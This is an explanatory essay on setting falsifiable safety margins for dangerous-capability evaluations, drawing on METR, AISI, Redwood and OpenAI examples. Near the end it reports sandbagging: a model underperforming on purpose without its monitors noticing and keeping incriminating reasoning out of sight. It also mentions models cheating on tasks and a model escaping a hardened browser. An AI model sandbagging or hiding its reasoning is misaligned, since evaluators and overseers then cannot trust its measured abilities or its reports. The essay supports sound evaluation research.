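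Few people in either group finished, so the partial results are more informative than the final ones. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks. The largest gap was on growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, but even that difference fell just short of statistical significance. The models may have helped people a little at most stages without getting many more of them to the end, but the trial was too small to tell whether that advantage was real. It also used models from mid-2025, so it can't show how much newer ones would help.

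## How to set a margin that could be proved wrong

A safety margin is a forecast of how much other people will be able to raise a model's score. An evaluator who measures 22.7% and adds a margin of 5.3 points is predicting that nobody will get more than 28% from the same model within the limits she names. She can base the forecast on how much earlier improvements raised scores, and she can publish it before anyone tries to beat it. This answers the objection that no result could count against a margin, because a score above 28% within those limits would show that hers was too small.

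### How much METR's own work raised scores

In 2024, METR advised developers to add a margin for later improvements, whether made by the developer or by someone who had stolen the model. To get a rough idea of the margin's size, it then built a series of agents on versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 and ran them on 195 tasks, which included repairing a faulty server, writing a simple web service and answering hard science questions with web access.

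The weakest GPT-4 agent used the raw model, before OpenAI trained it to follow instructions (a stage called post-training), in a basic harness with two tools. METR then tested OpenAI's first release and its June 2023 update in the same harness. Finally, it kept the June model and improved the harness in three steps. In the last step, the agent generated eight possible actions at every turn and took the one that a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, scored highest. Each attempt could use up to 500,000 tokens, and success rates had levelled off by that point.

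| Agent | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Raw GPT-4, basic harness | 5% ± 2 |
| June 2023 GPT-4, basic harness | 30% ± 6 |
| June 2023 GPT-4, METR's best harness | 38% ± 6 |

OpenAI's post-training added 26 points before rounding, about as much as moving from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 in the best harness. METR's own work added 8 points, which was not statistically significant. METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to raise an agent's ability dramatically once a developer has competently trained the model for such work, though it still expected substantial room for improvement.

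The margin an evaluator needs therefore depends on which version of the model she tested. She would have needed 33 points to cover METR's best result if she had tested only the raw model, but 8 if she had started from the June model.

It is less obvious how to apply those 8 points to another model. If a new agent scores 5%, adding 8 points gives 13%. But going from 30% to 38% also multiplies the odds of success by 1.43, and multiplying the new agent's odds by that factor gives a score of only 7%. The experiment can't show which method is right, so an evaluator has to pick one and commit to it before seeing further results.

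METR listed reasons why its estimates might be too high or too low. Its choice of tasks may have inflated the gains, and it spent only a day or two on the raw model. But it could fine-tune only through OpenAI's service, and it left out several obvious techniques. It also didn't test dangerous abilities, which OpenAI had probably done less to improve. METR called predictions made from these results "very approximate".

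Question-answering and reasoning tasks made up about 61% of the weighting, so the experiment doesn't cleanly measure headroom on long agentic tasks either. The same model did noticeably worse with two publicly available harnesses than with METR's simplest one, so part of any margin has to cover the evaluator's mistakes.

### From four scores to a ceiling

An evaluator who has only one score has to take a margin from experiments like METR's. If she has several scores, each obtained with more effort than the last, she can estimate a margin for the model she is testing.

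Suppose an agent scores 10% at first. She doubles the effort three times, and the score rises to 16%, 20% and 22.7%. "Effort" could mean tokens or days of staff time, as long as she measures it the same way throughout. The gains are 6, 4 and about 2.7 points, so each is two-thirds of the one before. If that ratio r holds, the remaining gains add up to a finite total:

ceiling = latest score + last gain × r / (1 − r)

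With r at two-thirds, r / (1 − r) is 2, so the remaining gains come to 5.3 points and the ceiling is 28%. The same pattern also gives a prediction for each further doubling:

| Effort, as a multiple of the first test | Score | |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10.0% | Measured |
| 2 | 16.0% | Measured |
| 4 | 20.0% | Measured |
| 8 | 22.7% | Measured |
| 16 | 24.4% | Predicted |
| 32 | 25.6% | Predicted |
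| 64 | 26.4% | Predicted |
| No limit | 28.0% | Predicted |

The formula works only if each doubling of effort adds less than the one before. On AISI's hacking tests, each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of points, so r equals 1 and the formula gives no answer. An evaluator who sees that pattern can still set a margin, but only for a stated amount of effort, such as 16 times her own.

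The ceiling is also very sensitive to noise. If the fourth score had been 23.7%, making the last two gains 4 and 3.7 points, the formula would give a ceiling of about 69%. If it had been 21.7%, the ceiling would be 23%. With 500 separate attempts at each level of effort, the last gain would have a standard error of 2.6 points, almost as large as the gain itself.

If effort means tokens, she can get a more precise estimate by giving every attempt the largest budget and recording how many tokens it had used when it succeeded. The four scores then come from the same 500 attempts, which cuts the standard error of the last gain to about 0.7 points. That error is still too large for her to rely on the last two gains alone. She should fit one curve to all the scores, use more tasks, and publish the upper end of the resulting range instead of the middle. For simplicity, we will assume from here on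 that she has done so and that the answer is still 28%.

### Letting another team try

The last step in METR's (2024) elicitation guidelines makes it possible to prove a margin wrong. METR advises evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and that their margin is large enough. To check these declarations, another team would ideally try to improve the model's score significantly, and the evaluators would later compare what agents can actually do with what they projected.

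In the example, the evaluator would write down that a score above 28% by any team using this model on these tasks refutes her margin. She has to settle a few details at the same time, or she could later argue that such a score doesn't count.

A team can exceed a claimed ceiling by chance. If the ceiling is 28% and the true rate is exactly 28%, a team that makes 500 independent attempts will exceed the ceiling about half the time. To be reasonably sure that the ceiling is too low, the team would need about 157 successes, or 31.4%. The evaluator who sets the ceiling should also say how she will count attempts in which the model cheats, which tools the other team may use, and when the claim expires.

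The outside team needs enough access to have a real chance of beating the margin. A team that can only send prompts to the public version might fail to beat a margin that an attacker with the model's weights would beat easily. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* recommends that companies give outside evaluators at least a version of the model without refusal training or the filters that block requests in normal use, preferably with good fine-tuning as well. It also recommends letting them publish their results.

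If the team fails, the margin gains some support, and we can calculate how much. Suppose the margin initially has a 30% chance of being too narrow, and a good team would expose that error 60% of the time. After one team fails, the chance that the margin is too narrow falls to 14.6%. After a second independent team fails, it falls to 6.4%. If each team had only a 10% chance of exposing the error, because it had little time or poor access, the same two failures would lower the chance only to 25.8%.

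The intermediate predictions are useful because they can be proved wrong sooner than the ceiling can. The curve gives 24.4% for 16 times the original effort. If a team puts in that much effort and reaches 27%, the score is still below the 28% ceiling, but the gains aren't shrinking as predicted, and the evaluator should recalculate the ceiling before relying on it.

### Danger thresholds of 25% and 40%

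Under METR's (2024) example protocol for testing autonomous abilities, developers adjust the measured score for expected improvements and compare the result with a threshold. To do this, they must decide how much risk of catastrophe to accept, estimate how likely a model with a given score is to cause one, and estimate how far the score might rise.

Suppose this work puts the danger threshold at 25%. The measured score of 22.7% is below it, but the ceiling of 28% is above it, so the evaluator can't rule out the capability. On her curve, an attacker would need between 16 and 32 times the effort of her first test to reach 25%. She could reasonably argue that an attacker limited to 16 times that effort would stay below the threshold, but she should then state that her conclusion depends on who the attackers are.

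If the threshold is 40%, the capability looks absent even after the adjustment. For that conclusion to be wrong, the true margin would have to be at least 17.3 points, more than three times her estimate. Disputes about margins matter most when a score is close to the threshold, so evaluators can save a lot of effort by first checking how close it is.

METR's protocol also covers measurement uncertainty. If a safety argument needs 95% confidence that a model is below a threshold, and the 95% interval includes the threshold, the evaluator should rerun all the tasks until the interval excludes it, correcting for early stopping. If she doesn't, she should treat the model as above the threshold. The developer therefore has to pay for the extra runs or accept the precautions.

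The protocol's scoring system gives a more concrete idea of what a margin means. METR sorted tasks into levels, each covering tasks about four times as long as the level below, starting at one to four minutes. An agent's score L is the sum of its success rates across the levels, and METR converts it into hours:

H = 4^L / 60

An agent that succeeds on 100%, 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% of tasks at the first five levels has an L of 3.34 and an H of 1.7 hours. If better elicitation raised L by 0.5, for example by lifting success from 50% to 85% at the fourth level and from 10% to 25% at the fifth, H would double to 3.4 hours. METR thought that if a model scored below one hour, the risk of a serious catastrophe was at most 0.1%, even if the developer then scaled the model up fourfold. This was a fixed numerical margin, though METR called it very conservative and had not checked the scoring scheme empirically.

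METR expected its early thresholds to be cautious enough that models might cross them without being dangerous. It suggested that a developer should then often pause and build better tests before paying for expensive safeguards. But it warned that developers under pressure could design the new tests to give the result they wanted. It called for independent experts to examine new tests and results, and for the public to be able to do so where possible.

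### Methods that nobody has tried yet

The 28% ceiling applies only to more of the same kind of effort. If the evaluator has been adding tokens, she can't tell from her four scores how a different harness would perform. A new one might start at 20% and climb past 40%. On a class of memory flaws, a new harness raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 5% to 71%, which would have exceeded any margin extrapolated from small changes to the old one.

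*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, describes testers as stand-ins for the people who might misuse a model. The testers' result puts an upper limit on the risk only if they are at least as capable as those people. A team of 100 full-time contractors probably outnumbers the terrorists likely to act alone and is probably more skilled, so those terrorists will probably fail at whatever the team fails at.

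The comparison stops holding when methods improve. Redwood points out that no company can assemble a team that stands in for the whole machine-learning research community over the coming years, so it suggests forecasting improvements and monitoring them. A developer can test the model under conditions like today's and repeat the test as harnesses and training methods improve. Its testers can read the same published research as an attacker, so they should remain a fair substitute for one.

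Monitoring works only while the developer can still respond, and Redwood relies on it only if the software stays secure on the developer's servers. Once anyone can download a model, or its weights are stolen, the developer can repeat the test but can't withdraw the model, so the margin has to cover all the improvements people might make later. An evaluator could therefore justify a narrow margin with a short expiry date for a model available only through the company's own service, and a much wider margin for the same model with open weights.

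AISI similarly uses elicitation experiments to judge what attackers with different levels of technical ability, expertise and computing power could achieve. Its Science of Evaluations team spent two months in 2025 standardising these experiments. Under the resulting checklist, researchers should set a baseline, decide in advance how they will analyse the results, run a pilot study, and keep test material out of the material they use to improve the agent. They should also report techniques that didn't work. If they reported only successes, anyone using the results to set a margin would overestimate the usual gain.

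AISI hopes elicitation experiments might eventually help forecast the abilities of later models at low cost, but presents this as an area of interest, not an established method. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* recommends a related approach, in which companies also run their tests on smaller models to work out how scores grow with training compute.

Evaluators could allow for unexpected results by recording how often models later exceed their published ceilings. Suppose an institute has published ceilings for 20 models, and a year later the best known results for two of them are above the ceiling. The institute could estimate that about one in ten of its margins fails within a year, although with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from 1% to 32%. The record would show whether the margins were too narrow on average, but it would not help evaluators predict the effect of a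 method unlike all the earlier ones.

### A published limit with a date on it

METR published a forecast of this kind with its test of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in late 2025. The model's 50% time horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, and METR projected how far OpenAI's models might get over the following six months. It resampled its data to get a range of plausible growth rates and starting points, and it allowed for OpenAI having had equally capable models internally before the release. It took the 97.5th percentile of the projections as its worst case, which was 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, about five times the measured value.

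METR thought most reasonable versions of the calculation would stay below 20 hours, which it considered too low for the catastrophes it was studying. It warned that an algorithmic breakthrough or an unusually large increase in compute could break the trend, and that it had been making such projections for only about eight months. It also relied on OpenAI's assurance, which it did not verify, that the company had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically.

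This forecast is a better model for a margin than a general warning that scores may be too low, because a reader can check it on a known date. But it turned out to be hard to check. METR estimated the longest horizon its suite could measure by imagining an agent that matched the best real result on each task. The estimate was about 10 hours, or about 15.5 without the faulty tasks, and METR treated it as a lower bound on what the suite could measure. A model that had passed 13 hours might therefore have been hard to tell from one that hadn't. METR has since added longer tasks, which makes later results less directly comparable with the forecast.

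Cheating also makes it hard to tell whether a model has passed the limit. GPT-5.6 Sol is under a limit of 13 hours 25 minutes if its cheating counts as failure (11.3 hours) and far over it if cheating counts as success (more than 270 hours). Claude Mythos Preview measured at least 16 hours, which doesn't refute METR's forecast because the forecast covered only OpenAI's models. But it does suggest that METR's worst case was less extreme than a 97.5th percentile sounds.

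### Why the same procedure costs less on a quiz

Testing a margin requires repeating the elicitation, which is expensive on agentic tests. METR designed its protocol for a small team with a budget of a few million dollars and about a month. It recommended a compute budget for each attempt of at least twice what a human would be paid to do the task. For a 32-hour task at an illustrative $100 an hour, that is at least $6,400 per attempt, or $64,000 for ten attempts.

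Doubling the effort at each level makes this worse. If each level needs fresh attempts, the four levels in the example take 1, 2, 4 and 8 units, or 15 in total. An outside team that wants to test the next prediction needs 16, more than the evaluator used for all four levels combined.

On a knowledge test, the costs also double, but they start very low. Calderon and colleagues could run all their questions on a frontier model for about $500, so 16 times as much effort would cost $8,000. Ways to improve the score are also cheaper to try. An evaluator can reword the prompt, add worked examples, let the model reason first, take the most common of several answers, or train the model on half the questions and test it on the rest. An outside team with the right access could repeat most of this in days.

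The extrapolation can still fail when a new method appears. Letting models reason before answering was once new, and it helped the models Calderon and colleagues tested recall many stored facts that they had failed to recall directly. A margin for open questions set by trying different prompts, without reasoning, would have been too low.

The lower cost also doesn't apply to the claim people usually care about, which concerns what the model could look up or do. A margin on a quiz covers only how much more the model might turn out to know.

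### How companies explain their results

The 2025 essay that criticised OpenAI's hacking results also complained that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published test results and concluded that their models weren't too dangerous, usually without explaining how the results supported that conclusion. Many of the scores weren't low. For example, OpenAI's o3 matched or beat human experts on most of the biology tests the company reported, and OpenAI didn't say why that fell short of a dangerous capability.

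The essay found a similar gap at the other two companies. Google DeepMind published results from six multiple-choice tests to support its view that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked dangerous abilities in biology and related fields, but it didn't compare the model to human experts. Anthropic said that Claude Sonnet 4 was below its "thresholds of concern" for biological weapons, but it mostly didn't explain what the thresholds meant or which tests the decision depended on. The essay's complaint covered hacking tests as well as biology questions, so the missing explanation wasn't limited to one test format.

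The essay also described what amount to accidental versions of the outside-team test. Anthropic reported 0.21 for an earlier Claude model on a set of AI research tasks, while METR had got 0.51 from the same model on the same tasks. When Google DeepMind recalculated one of its own scores to allow several attempts, it rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72. Other researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better elicitation and raised the result on one set from 5% to 100%, so a margin on Meta's original result would have had to be at least 95 percentage points to hold.

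Those examples were cherry-picked, by the essay's own account, so they don't show how large a typical gap is. And Meta's model wasn't dangerous, so refuting a margin doesn't show that a model is a threat.

The essay asked companies to explain how they interpret their results and what would change their minds, and suggested that this should be easy. One reader replied that companies have little reason to explain this, because they report what benefits them. A more sympathetic defence is that a published threshold could tempt a developer to stop improving its agent just short of it, and that a judgement based on many kinds of evidence is hard to reduce to a score. But a company could publish a margin and an outside team's attempt to beat it without giving up its wider judgement.

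OpenAI's own rules leave room for such additions. Its policy on severe risks, the *Preparedness Framework*, sets capability thresholds in several areas, called High and, above that, Critical. It commits the company not to deploy models that pass them until its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticises the revised policy for including very little about the evaluations themselves or how much assurance OpenAI would need.

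In August 2026, OpenAI had to apply the policy to a model close to the upper level, Critical. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it "cannot rule out" this level for the model it later released as GPT-6 Astra. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls and extended its monitoring to all uses of the model as an agent.

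That roughly matches METR's rule about confidence intervals. OpenAI couldn't show that the model was below the line, so it took precautions as if the model might be above it, and kept testing. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI also promised to revise the framework to bring its safeguards together across training and deployment.

The further tests removed the doubt. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that the model might have seen some of the material in training, so it built a new version from 20 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did far better on the new version than GPT-5.6 Sol, used far fewer tokens, and found two unknown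 flaws. Working with experts, Astra also broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI rated it Critical, the first of its models to reach that level.

These posts explain much more clearly than the 2025 reports why the evidence supports the conclusion, but that conclusion is a finding of danger, which needs no margin. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol High rather than Critical, which is a claim that Sol lacked certain abilities. Yet neither the August nor the September post gives a score that would have ruled out Critical, an allowance for further elicitation, or separate rules for knowledge tests and agentic tests. Every result OpenAI described in support of the Critical rating came from a model building working attacks, not from a knowledge test.

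Evaluators who want to rule out a capability in the next model may also have to allow a larger margin for sandbagging. In its *Safety overview* (2026), published when Astra was released, OpenAI reported that when testers pushed the model to underperform on purpose, it could do so without its monitors noticing. It also found that Astra was less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its written reasoning. METR's limit for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max depended partly on reading the model's reasoning and finding no sign of sandbagging, and that check will be less useful if models can hide sandbagging.

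OpenAI has since put more emphasis on safeguards. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November 2026, covers isolated environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse after release. Once a company rates a model Critical in an area, it has nothing left to rule out there, and its case for safety must rest on measures like these.

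Margins still matter for the models OpenAI rates lower. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported that on 5 November OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber, which it rated Critical, to a small group of vetted customers. The same day, it opened the older GPT-5.6 Cyber, which it had rated High, to every customer in its programme for authorised security work. The lower rating implies that GPT-5.6 Cyber can't do what the Critical definition describes. A published ceiling would let those customers, many of them professional hackers, test that claim.
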